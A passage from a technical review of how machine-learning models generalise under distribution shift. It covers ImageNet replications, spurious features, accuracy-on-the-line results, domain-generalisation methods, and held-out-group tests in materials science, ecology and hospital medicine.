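Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the matched photographs, 3.2 points lower on photographs that at least 70% of workers had marked, and 2.1 points higher on the ten photographs in each class with the highest selection frequency. All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs of the same classes from the same website.

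*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examined why the new images were harder even though their selection frequencies matched ImageNet's, and traced most of the accuracy gap to the matching itself. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. ImageNet's creators had already filtered out most confusing images, but the Flickr candidates still included many. A candidate with a high measured frequency was therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same frequency to be a confusing image that had scored high by chance. In a simplified model with illustrative numbers, ten judgements per image produce a test set that is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like the unfiltered candidates.

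Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this difference, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained. The "statistical bias" in their title refers to this flaw in data collection, not to the squared bias of a model.

Both groups agree that the new images are harder, but on the second account most of the drop is poor evidence of how fragile the classifiers are. Some of the added error may be label noise, if the new set has more images whose correct label is debatable. CIFAR-10, for which Recht and colleagues also collected new images, provides some evidence against this. People did about equally well on the old and new images that were hardest for the models. Convolutional networks also shared many errors on CIFAR-10, which suggests bias, but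 the researchers did not measure how much of the added error was shared.

### Unusual poses and misleading textures

ObjectNet differs more from ImageNet. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes it as 50,000 real photographs of objects in unusual arrangements, with varied poses, camera angles and backgrounds. Of its 313 classes, 113 also occur in ImageNet. If the chairs in ImageNet mostly stand upright in furnished rooms, a model can learn to recognise them partly by their orientation and surroundings. Those cues are missing for a chair lying on a bathroom floor. More photographs of the usual kind would add few such chairs, so this kind of bias could persist. But accuracy on ObjectNet also rises with accuracy on ImageNet, so better models remove part of the error, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether the rest is bias.

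In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly answered "cat", while networks trained on ImageNet mostly answered "elephant". This error is largely bias, because networks of several designs made it and averaging their predictions would still favour the elephant.

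A network with the same architecture relied much more on shape when it was trained on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The architecture was therefore flexible enough to learn shape, and its preference for texture came from the data and from what training picks up most easily. Changing the data removed much of the bias, whereas enlarging the network instead would have left texture just as useful for predicting the class. The pictures with conflicting cues are artificial, so they show what networks rely on, but not how much of their error on ordinary photographs comes from texture.

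### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary and shifted accuracy for more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a line when both accuracies were plotted on a probit scale. This scale replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains.

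| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Re-collected images (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | Re-collected images (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pre-trained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
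| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Recht and colleagues had already proposed a simple model that produces such lines. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Under their assumptions, accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier's accuracy falls by the same amount on the probit scale. A drop of 0.4 on that scale lowers an accuracy of 80% to 67%, 90% to 81%, and 99% to 97%.

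Miller and colleagues also varied model size, regularisation and training time, and trained on between 1% and 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images. These changes moved models only along the line. On such shifts, the model with the best ordinary accuracy also has the best shifted accuracy, and shrinking a model improves its shifted accuracy only if it also improves its ordinary accuracy. This contradicts the claim that simpler models are better for shifted data, and agrees with the theory of wide random-feature models under covariate shift.

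It is harder to tell whether the bias is persistent. Extending the straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted to their ImageNet results gives a score of 90.8% on the new images for a model with perfect accuracy on the original ones, a gap of 9 points. On the probit scale, which fits better, any rising line leads to 100% on both sets. The most accurate model in their study scored 83%, so the answer depends on how one extrapolates.

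Miller and colleagues use a simple model to explain when classifiers' accuracies before and after a shift should fall on a line. The model has two classes with opposite centres, and noise spreads the inputs equally in every direction around each centre. The shift rescales the centres and the noise, then moves the centres in a random direction. In high dimensions, this direction is almost perpendicular to the one a linear classifier uses, so the move hardly affects its accuracy. If the centres move by half the standard deviation of the noise, a classifier's shifted accuracy has a 95% probability of being within 0.25 of the line on the probit scale in 30 dimensions, and within 0.025 in 3,072 dimensions.

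The argument fails if the shift is related to the features the classifier uses, or if it changes which directions vary most. Miller and colleagues tested the second case by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was only 0.44 when the noise was independent in every pixel, but 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

### Where the line breaks or reverses

The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and new data did not hold on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images used to test tumour detection. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored between 50% (chance) and 95% on images from a new hospital.

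In the same data, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that accuracy at a new hospital can fall as accuracy at the familiar hospitals rises. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained the final layer of each for one to ten passes through the data, with ten new seeds each time. For most of the ten networks, longer training slightly raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The pattern was clearer in a second set of 24,000 final layers, trained to rely on different features from one another, where accuracy at the familiar and new hospitals rose together up to a point, beyond which one rose as the other fell.

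Bias and variance are probably both present here. The ten networks had similar accuracy at familiar hospitals but differed at the new one, which suggests variance across seeds. The decline with longer training appeared in nearly all of them, which suggests that the networks tend to learn the same unhelpful features. Stopping earlier is one way to limit a model's complexity, so a simpler model did better on shifted data in this case, although the experiment changed only the final layer.

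Teney and colleagues found inverse relations to varying degrees in four of five further data sets. They argue that earlier studies missed these relations by comparing only models with high ordinary accuracy, all trained for the same time. When they restricted their own data in this way and pooled the seeds, the inverse relation was no longer visible.

Their explanation is the same as in the earlier example of a feature that reverses, where using a spurious feature lowers error in training and raises it at test time. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) shows this in an experiment with trucks. Strengthening the link between colour and vehicle type in the training data from 0.75 to 0.9 raised measured accuracy on trucks by 4.2%, but lowered precision on a test set without the link by 21%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy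 on the wrong line*, show that noisy training data can also reverse the relation when many irrelevant features are available.

The positive lines may partly result from the choice of test sets. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift reveals whether a model relies on spurious features. Under these conditions, ordinary and shifted accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. Most of the leading benchmarks show such a correlation, so the researchers conclude that they are poor tests of reliance on spurious features.

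A positive correlation across a whole test set can also hide a negative one in part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 710 to 4,200 models per data set and searched the shifted test images for subsets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. The table gives the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

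| Shifted test data | All images | Largest such subset | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| TerraIncognita, wildlife at another location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
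| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

In TerraIncognita, the correlation was 0.89 over all images but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. The excluded images resembled the training data; one example showed a bobcat in daylight in the centre of the picture. The subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures.

A search for negative correlations tends to find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets with one group of models and tested them on another. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a weak positive one, so difficulty alone does not explain the negative correlations. The subsets show that such images are common in these collections, but they may not be as common in the data a model receives in use.

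Teney and colleagues suggest informally that the relation weakens and then reverses as the shift gets larger. The table does not fit this well if the size of the shift means how different the images look. Sketches differ from photographs far more visibly than one hospital's X-rays differ from another's, yet the sketches have the smallest subset and the X-rays the largest. It probably matters more whether the training data contain a convenient feature that becomes misleading in the test data.

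### Models trained on broad web data

CLIP models learn from images and their captions on the web. They can classify a picture by comparing it with a written description of each class, without training on the data set being tested. Miller and colleagues found that two CLIP models used in this way on CIFAR-10 lay slightly above the usual line, so they lost less accuracy on the re-collected images than other models with the same accuracy on the original test set.

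Networks trained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 without further training lost even less accuracy. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from patterns that models learn from the CIFAR-10 training images but hold less well in the new ones. These networks still did worse on the new images than on the old, so some of the drop has another cause. After further training on CIFAR-10, such networks returned to the usual line.

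Pre-training on ImageNet changed the relation for the wildlife cameras but not for satellite images, which are all taken from above. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help models classify images from cameras in new places. Their conjecture fits the general point that extra data reduce persistent bias only if they contain what the original data lack.

Teney and colleagues cite work by Fang and colleagues, which found that CLIP's robustness comes from the distribution of its training data rather than the quantity. This could be because broad data teaches a model features that work even for kinds of images it has never seen, or simply because the data includes images like those in the test set.

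Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, point out that older test sets deliberately differed from the training data in style, whereas web data may already contain the same styles. They trained CLIP models on web images chosen to exclude the test set's style, and found that examples in that style account for a significant part of CLIP's performance, though not necessarily all of it. To the extent that CLIP relies on such examples, its high accuracy on drawings is not evidence of better extrapolation, because drawings are within the support of its training data. Users who need to classify drawings still benefit, but those whose images are unlike anything on the web cannot count on the same accuracy.

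### Training for patterns that stay the same

Instead of collecting broader data, developers can try to make a model ignore patterns that vary between the environments they already have. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proposes a method, REx, that penalises differences in error between training environments. Its simpler version minimises

sum of the errors in all environments + β · (variance of these errors)

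where a larger β puts more weight on equal errors.

In ColoredMNIST, colour predicts the label correctly for 80% of digits in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. The digit's shape predicts it correctly for 75% in all three. A model that uses colour has training errors of 0.20 and 0.10, a total of 0.30. A model that uses shape has an error of 0.25 in both, a total of 0.50, so ordinary training selects the colour model. The variance of the two errors is 0.0025 for the colour model and zero for the shape model. When β is above 80, the variance penalty adds more than 0.20 to the colour model's total, and the method selects the shape model.

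The name comes from a second version, which minimises the worst error over weighted combinations of environments, including some with negative weights. With weights of 2 and −1, the colour model's error is 2 × 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.30, the same as if colour predicted the label correctly 70% of the time. This continues the step from 90% to 80%. The shape model's error stays at 0.25. Extending the trend to the test environment would require weights of 8 and −7.

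In the REx experiments, the simpler version reached 68.7% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training and 73.0% for a network that saw only grey images. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), an earlier method with a similar aim, reached 66.9%. Some of these results used settings tuned on the test environment, which is not possible when the shift is unknown.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed to compare such methods under equal conditions. They tested nine methods on seven data sets, with three ways of choosing settings, and found that ordinary training, done carefully, matched or beat the other methods. REx also did no better than ordinary training when its developers tested it on four of the data sets, with settings chosen on the training environments.

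| Method | ColoredMNIST, average of three environments | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 52.0% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 67.5% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 78.1% | 84.4% | 66.6% |
| REx | 52.1% | 77.9% | 85.8% | 66.7% |

REx lost its advantage even on ColoredMNIST, as IRM did in the comparison described earlier, because models that use colour score higher in the training environments. On the other three data sets, the method may have little to correct. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that such methods suit data with a simple spurious feature that changes strongly, such as colour, and work less well when the shifts are subtle and involve many features, as in much of DomainBed.

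The same paper includes a version of ColoredMNIST in which more data did help. With 500 training examples, a network trained in the ordinary way scored 69.0% on shifted data, and one that saw only grey images scored 82.0%. With 2,000 examples, the scores were 90.0% and 93.0%, so the gap shrank from 13 points to 3. IRM's advantage over ordinary training also shrank, from 3 points to 1. The gaps probably shrank because shape predicts the label almost perfectly in this version, so colour adds little once a network has learned shape. In the original version, shape predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time, so using colour still improves training accuracy however much data one adds.

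Pre-trained weights also complicate DomainBed comparisons. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the task does not address these weights, which may leak information about the test environment. Some of the apparent success of ordinary training may therefore come from the pre-training data.

### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

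Researchers still use variants of ImageNet to test current models. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) evaluates CLIP on ImageNet-V2, on two sets of sketches and other artistic renditions, and on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that ImageNet-trained models misclassify. Training on broad web data has done the most to narrow the gap in performance between photographs and other styles, because these styles are common on the web.

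Unusual versions of familiar objects still cause errors. *OODBench* (2026) gives the example of a skateboard shaped like a cake, which vision-language models misclassify or ignore. The paper attributes such failures to a mismatch between the object and the image-text combinations in the models' training data. That data may include many cakes and many skateboards but no cake-shaped skateboard. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) warns that models with strong results on everyday photographs may do much worse on medical images, charts, documents and screenshots.

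Spurious features also remain a problem in models trained on very large data sets. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (June 2025) introduced SpuriVerse, a test using images with misleading cues, on which the best large vision-language model was only 37.9% accurate. Its error rate was therefore 62.1%. If retraining the model gave a similar score, bias would also make up at least 62.1% of that error, so averaging several copies could remove less than half of it. Newer models may score higher. But Salaudeen, in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, disputes the assumption that training on very large data sets guarantees accurate predictions in use. If cows nearly always stand on grass in a larger data set, a model trained on it can still learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow.

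## Evidence from ecology, materials science and medicine

Scientific data usually come in groups, such as the plots of one forest, the compounds of one chemical family or the patients of one hospital. A model trained on some groups often has to make predictions for others. Researchers in ecology, materials science and medicine therefore test models on whole groups held out of training. Several of these tests compare simple and complex models, but most report only an error score, without separating bias from variance.

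### Why random splits hide failures

The usual test is k-fold cross-validation. It divides the data at random into k parts, trains a model on all parts but one, tests it on the remaining part, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing. If nearby data points resemble each other, most test points will closely resemble points in the training data. According to *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for Species Distribution Modeling* (2025), this inflates accuracy estimates because the test does not measure how well a model extrapolates to new regions.

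Suppose an unmeasured soil condition makes trees in each forest grow faster or slower than would be predicted from the inputs. This effect has variance 4 across forests, and measurement noise has variance 1. A flexible model can identify each forest from its inputs and learn its effect, whereas a simple model predicts the average over all forests. With ample data, the flexible model has a mean squared error of 1 on a random split, and the simple model has an error of 5. In a new forest, the flexible model applies the effect of the most similar known forest. If the two forests' effects are unrelated, its error is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, while the simple model's error is still 5. Choosing the model with the lower error on a random split therefore gives the worse model for new forests.

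How the extra 8 units divide between bias and variance depends on what changes between training runs. If each run uses different forests, the borrowed effect varies from run to run, so half of the added error is variance. If the runs only redraw trees from the same forests, the borrowed effect stays the same and all of the added error is bias.

To avoid this problem, ecologists hold out geographic blocks, ideally separated by at least the distance over which measurements remain correlated. Roberts et al. (2017) suggest validating models on data from other regions or from spatially distinct subsets, partly because many popular methods, such as random forests and neural networks, cannot account for dependence between data points. *Random forest and spatial cross-validation performance in predicting species abundance distributions*, by Mushagalusa, Fandohan and Glèlè Kakaï, cites several studies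 that found larger errors for random forests under spatial cross-validation than under standard cross-validation.

Testing a model on a held-out group does not always test extrapolation. The group may contain inputs similar to the training data, inputs outside the training support, a different relation between inputs and outputs, or a mixture of these. A low score therefore needs further analysis before it counts as evidence for persistent bias.

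### Held-out clusters of materials

*Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning* (Muckley, Saal and colleagues, 2022) compared simple and complex models on nine data sets with 158 to 4,175 examples each. Six were about materials, with targets such as melting temperature and concrete strength. The targets in the other three were fish weight, aircraft wing noise and the number of rings in abalone shells.

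For the extrapolation test, an algorithm sorted each data set into three to ten clusters of similar inputs, and the researchers assigned whole clusters to training, validation or testing. They also split the data at random for comparison, and repeated each kind of split ten times.

The simple model was a straight line in a single engineered feature. To find this feature, the researchers raised the original inputs to various powers or took their logarithms, then multiplied two to five of the results together. They did this 500,000 times for each split and kept the product that correlated best with the target in the validation data. For the strength of concrete, one such product was

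√cement · days^(1/4) / (√fine aggregate · water^(3/2))

The complex models were a random forest and a neural network that used all the original inputs. The table gives the root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the true values in the test set, so a perfect model scores 0 and a model that always predicts the test-set average scores 1.

| Split | Median error, linear models | Median error, complex models | Comparisons won by linear models |
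| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.67 | 0.33 | 13% |
| Held-out clusters | 0.81 | 0.77 | 40% |

The linear models' error was twice that of the complex models on random splits, but only about 5% higher on held-out clusters. Squaring the errors gives mean squared error as a share of the test set's variance, which rose from 11% to 59% for the complex models and from 45% to 66% for the linear ones. Part of the rise may come from the measure itself, because true values usually vary less within a cluster of similar materials than across the whole data set, and dividing by a smaller spread gives a larger figure. But this affects both kinds of model, so it does not explain why the gap between them nearly closed.

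The linear models did best on fish weight and heat capacity, where they almost always beat the complex models on held-out clusters. In these data sets, their engineered features were closely related to the target, with a squared correlation above 0.85. Fish weight is roughly a product of the fish's dimensions, so a formula of that form can still hold for larger fish, while a random forest's prediction levels off. The linear models probably did better because they had the right form, and a simple model of the wrong form would not have had this advantage.

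The comparison slightly favored the linear models, because the researchers chose the engineered feature using a validation cluster, a second region of the data that the complex models never used. They also left the random forest and the network at their default settings. Muckley and colleagues argue that tuning often improves accuracy on random splits but worsens extrapolation. Still, settings chosen on the validation cluster might have helped the complex models too.

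A straight line with two coefficients is also more complex than it looks if a search chose its input from half a million candidates. Muckley and colleagues describe the method as moving complexity from the model into the features. When they added the engineered feature to the inputs of the complex models, extrapolation improved or stayed the same in most cases, so part of the benefit came from the feature rather than the straight line.

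These results show that complex models can lose most of their advantage when they extrapolate. The complex models still did better in 60% of the comparisons, so the results don't show that the simpler model is better on average. They also don't show persistent bias, because the researchers did not vary the amount of training data or estimate bias separately.

### Held-out chemical elements

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, provide better evidence on persistent bias. They used three databases of materials, with 76,000, 146,000 and about a million entries, and mainly predicted formation energy, the energy a compound absorbs or releases when it forms from its elements. For each of over 700 tests, they removed every material of one kind from the training data, such as all compounds containing magnesium or all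 crystals with a certain symmetry.

The researchers compared two decision-tree methods (random forests and boosted trees) with three kinds of neural network. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the true values. In the 146,000-entry database, a graph neural network called ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the held-out elements, compared with 68% for boosted trees. Results for held-out crystal symmetries were even better.

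Most of the test materials resembled the training data, so the models were extrapolating less than it appears. Li and colleagues took the features that each model used to represent materials, projected them onto a two-dimensional map, and measured how densely the training data covered each test material's position. When magnesium compounds were held out of the training data, 76% of them lay in well-covered regions. When materials with five or more elements were held out, 92% did.

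When oxygen was the held-out element, 87% of its compounds lay outside the regions covered by the training data. R² was close to zero for these compounds and above 0.9 for the rest. This is evidence for defining extrapolation by the support of the training data, provided that support is measured in suitable features. However, density on the map only roughly predicted which individual materials had large errors.

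The way a model represents elements can bring a new element inside the support of the training data. ALIGNN and the tree methods describe an element by properties such as its electronegativity and its position in the periodic table, so a missing element lies between known ones. A language model that reads descriptions of crystals did worse than the other models on most held-out elements, although it was accurate on random splits. Li and colleagues suspect that it treats each element's symbol as a separate token, which may not convey that two elements are chemically similar.

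This kind of transfer does not require a large model or a large data set. With only about 1,200 structures made from six neighbouring metals, from chromium to copper, boosted trees reached an R² between 0.87 and 0.93 on the metal left out of training, compared with 0.93 on a random split.

The clear failures were hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. Every model overestimated the formation energies of hydrogen and fluorine compounds, and the three neural networks tended to do the same for oxygen compounds. Models with such different designs are unlikely to share an error by chance, so most of the error is probably bias. Label noise is an unlikely explanation because the energies are computed.

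ALIGNN still ranked many of these compounds correctly, with correlations between predicted and true values of about 0.7 for hydrogen compounds and 0.9 for oxygen compounds. The best linear correction would give an R² of about 0.49 for hydrogen and 0.81 for oxygen, the squares of these correlations. Fitting that correction would require some compounds of the missing element, but far fewer than training a new model.

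Adding training data that lacked the held-out element did not remove the error. With fluorine held out, ALIGNN's error on fluorine compounds rose as the training set grew from 100 to 100,000 materials. With hydrogen held out, the error fell at first and then rose. When the test materials instead had five or more elements, and so mostly resembled the training data, error kept falling as the training set grew.

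The rise was largest in the database of a million entries, where increasing the training set from 10,000 to 1,000,000 materials raised the average error on hydrogen compounds fivefold. A model trained on 1% of the hydrogen-free materials had errors centred near zero. With more data, the errors shifted towards overestimates and became more spread out. With the larger data set, the model probably fit the chemistry of the other elements more closely, and hydrogen does not follow that pattern.

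Here the bias appears to grow with more data of the same kind, which is a stronger claim than the usual one that bias persists. The underlying physics is the same for all elements, so the cause is missing inputs rather than a change in the relation between inputs and outputs.

Longer training had a similar effect. Boosting adds trees in rounds, so more rounds make the model more complex. When fluorine compounds were held out of training, the error on them fell for about 20 rounds and then rose, while the error on familiar materials continued to fall. Stopping at about 20 rounds would therefore have given a simpler model that was more accurate on fluorine compounds.

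The random forest was the best or second-best model for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, although it was one of the two least accurate on random splits. For easier elements such as iron and bismuth, ALIGNN had much lower errors than the other models. Models that did better on random splits generally did better across all held-out elements. These results give some support for using simpler models on the hardest tests, but ALIGNN, the more complex model, did better on most of the others.

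Li and colleagues varied the amount of data and training time but did not compare one architecture at many sizes, so their results don't show whether a much larger network would reduce the bias. They also chose all model settings on random splits. Later work on atomistic networks also found large shared errors. In the ensembles of Tolloso and colleagues, these occurred on high-energy arrangements of atoms.

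### Species in new regions

Species distribution models use variables such as temperature, rainfall and soil to predict where a species can live. Ecologists often need these predictions for a region the species has only recently invaded, or for a future climate. Most studies measure accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen site with the species gets a higher score than a randomly chosen site without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance.

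Some of the earlier studies favoured simple models. In *Assessing transferability of ecological models*, Wenger and Olden (2012) tested models on non-random held-out groups. Random forests and neural networks fitted the data well but transferred poorly unless the researchers limited their complexity. In *Simpler Species Distribution Models Yield Better Predictions* (2013), the same researchers describe five models of brook trout in the western United States. The simplest transferred best to new places, although it fitted the original data worst. They argue that the relation between a species and its environment varies from place to place, so a complex model fits details that hold only locally.

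Lauria, Power and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transferability of Habitat Suitability Models of Nephrops norvegicus among Fished Areas*, also recommend simpler models, but on weaker evidence. They modelled the density of Norway lobster burrows on five fishing grounds and applied models from one ground to another. Most models could predict burrow density elsewhere, and the best-fitting models were not clearly better at this than their close competitors. This suggests that a simpler model may be nearly as accurate in a new area, but not that it is more accurate.

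Other studies favour flexible methods. Valavi, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive performance of presence-only species distribution models*, found that flexible methods outperformed traditional regression when the researchers controlled the methods' complexity. This is compatible with Wenger and Olden (2012), whose random forests and neural networks failed when nothing limited their complexity. A suitably limited random forest may be effectively simpler than an unlimited one, though both are more flexible than a regression.

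*Flexible species distribution modelling methods perform well on spatially separated testing data* (Valavi, Elith and colleagues, 2023) compared random and spatial splits for 171 species. On spatially separated data, an average of five different methods had the highest AUC more often than any single method. The improvement suggests that the methods made different mistakes, but it does not measure variance alone, because different types of model can also have different biases, which partly cancel when averaged.

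Every method was best for at least a few species. A random forest whose trees could make only two successive splits had mediocre average accuracy. On spatially separated data, however, it came first for more species than an ordinary forest with balanced sampling did, even though the ordinary forest had better average accuracy.

Spatial separation alone also does not show that a model had to extrapolate, since a distant valley can have the same climate and soil as one in the training data. Valavi and colleagues therefore counted the test sites where at least one environmental variable lay outside its training range. This count can still miss new combinations of familiar values, such as a hot, wet site when the training data contain only hot, dry sites and cool, wet sites.

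*A Test of Species Distribution Model Transferability Across Environmental and Geographic Space* (Charney, Record and colleagues, 2021) reports much larger failures. The researchers tested 11 algorithms on 108 tree species in the western United States. All did well in the region where they were fitted, but a substantial portion of the models did worse than chance in other regions. No algorithm was significantly better than the others at transferring to a new region. When the researchers held out parts of the range of environments instead of regions, generalised additive models (regressions that fit a smooth curve to each variable) did best on average, but their accuracy also fell most steeply as the environments became less like those in the training data.

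A score below chance can mean that the relation between a variable and the species reverses in the new region, in which case retraining on the original region would not help. Such a score can also come from variance, because a model that ranks new sites arbitrarily will score below 0.5 about half the time. Telling these apart would require retraining the models on separate samples from the original region and checking whether they fail in the same places.

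### Testing one kind of complexity at a time

*Interaction Effects Do Not Consistently Improve the Transferability of Species Distribution Models* (Viana, Cardador and Clavero, 2026) took two common methods and changed only whether they could model interactions between variables, whereas comparisons between algorithms change many things at once. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. For example, the invasive giant bamboo in Japan responds positively to canopy cover in cool places and negatively in warm ones.

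The researchers fitted models for 1,158 species with boosted regression trees and with MaxEnt, which compares conditions at recorded sites with those in the surrounding area. They tested the models for some species on independent surveys in their native areas. For plants and birds introduced elsewhere, they trained the models on the native range and tested them in the new range.

On average, allowing interactions changed AUC by −0.003 for MaxEnt and 0.001 for boosted trees. For about 84% of species, interactions had no significant effect that was consistent across the two methods. Accuracy improved under both methods for 8.1% of species and declined under both for 8.5%.

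Even these consistent changes may partly reflect chance. Interactions significantly improved transfer for 21% of species with MaxEnt and 29% with boosted trees, and worsened it for 24% with each method. If the two methods' results were unrelated, transfer would improve with both for about 6% of species (0.21 × 0.29) and worsen with both for about 6% (0.24 × 0.24). The observed shares are only slightly higher. The correlation between the gains with the two methods was just 0.05, so a gain with one barely predicts a gain with the other.

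Viana and colleagues also looked for conditions under which interactions help, but the number of records, the type of species and the share of unfamiliar environments in the test area had no relevant effect. If extrapolation generally favoured simpler models, interactions should have done more harm where more of the environment was new. The study is therefore evidence against a general rule, although it covers only one form of complexity and two settings for it.

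The choice of input variables can affect transfer more than the smoothness of a model's response curves. In *Improving Transferability of Introduced Species' Distribution Models*, Verbruggen, Tyberghein and colleagues (2013) studied a seaweed native to Australian waters that has invaded the Mediterranean. They trained MaxEnt models in one range and tested them in the other. Reducing the inputs from eight variables to four improved transfer in all eight matched comparisons. Some models were barely better than chance, with an AUC below 0.6, while the best scored between 0.90 and 0.93. Restricting the models to smoother response curves made little difference, possibly because the two settings did not differ much in complexity.

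The remaining variables were mean sea temperature, salinity, phosphate and water transparency. This resembles the earlier example in which removing a spurious feature protected the model. A variable that marks the boundary of a species' range in Australia may only be correlated with the real cause, and that correlation can differ in the Mediterranean. But the researchers used records from both ranges to select the four variables, so the selection relied partly on information about the test region. The study also covered only one species, and the researchers warn that the result may not extend to others.

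A very large pre-trained model can transfer well too. In *A Niche in the Machine*, Dinnage and Warren tested TabPFN, a network pre-trained on millions of artificial data sets to make predictions from tables. After further training on species data, it had a mean AUC of 0.762 over 226 species, compared with 0.732 for the best traditional method. When the researchers removed all training points within 10 kilometres of a test site, the scores were 0.699 and 0.683, so TabPFN's lead shrank from 0.030 to 0.016. The two tests are not exactly comparable, because about 41 species had too few data for the second.

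As with wide random-feature models, TabPFN's size is a poor guide to how complex its predictions are for a given species. Its artificial training data are weighted towards simple causal explanations, so its predictions may follow a fairly smooth relation when it has few records.

The ecological evidence thus includes individual cases in which a simpler model was best, but does not show that simple models are better in general. Persistent bias is plausible where a species meets new competitors or predators, because the same climate then no longer implies the same chance of survival, but the transfer studies do not measure this bias. An invading species may also still be spreading, so a model that correctly predicts a site is suitable can be counted as wrong because the species has not arrived yet.

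### Models at new hospitals

In medicine, a hospital that contributed no training data is the equivalent of a held-out region. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, showed how a model can exploit differences between hospitals. They trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in about 34% of the Mount Sinai images and about 1% of the NIH images.

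Networks could identify the source of an image with more than 99.9% accuracy, partly from markers that technicians place next to the patient. That alone is enough for a high score. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the other images did. Scoring every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore gives an AUC of

½ + ½ · (0.91 − 0.20) ≈ 0.86

without any information about the lungs. A network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.82 on images from Indiana University. When the researchers artificially increased the difference in pneumonia rates between the two training sources, accuracy on those sources improved, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana.

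A random split cannot reveal this problem, because the markers predict pneumonia equally well in the training and test data. Adding more images from the same two sources would not make the markers less useful, so the bias should persist. Separately trained networks would probably also learn to use the markers, because networks can detect them easily. Zech and colleagues did not test this by comparing errors across several training runs, so the evidence for bias is indirect.

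A large drop at a new hospital can have other causes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated a model that the software company Epic had supplied to hundreds of American hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the AUC at the University of Michigan's hospital was 0.63. At a commonly used threshold, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

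The model was clearly much less useful there than its developer's figures suggested. But AUC also depends on which patients a hospital treats, so the fall in AUC does not measure bias. Suppose a model predicts every patient's true risk exactly. If half the patients have a 2% risk and half have a 20% risk, its AUC is 0.73. At a hospital where the two risks are 5% and 15%, the same model has an AUC of 0.64, although it has no bias at either hospital. The AUC can also change if two evaluations define sepsis differently, because the same patient may count as a case in only one of them. The study tested a single finished model, so it does not show whether a simpler one would have done better.

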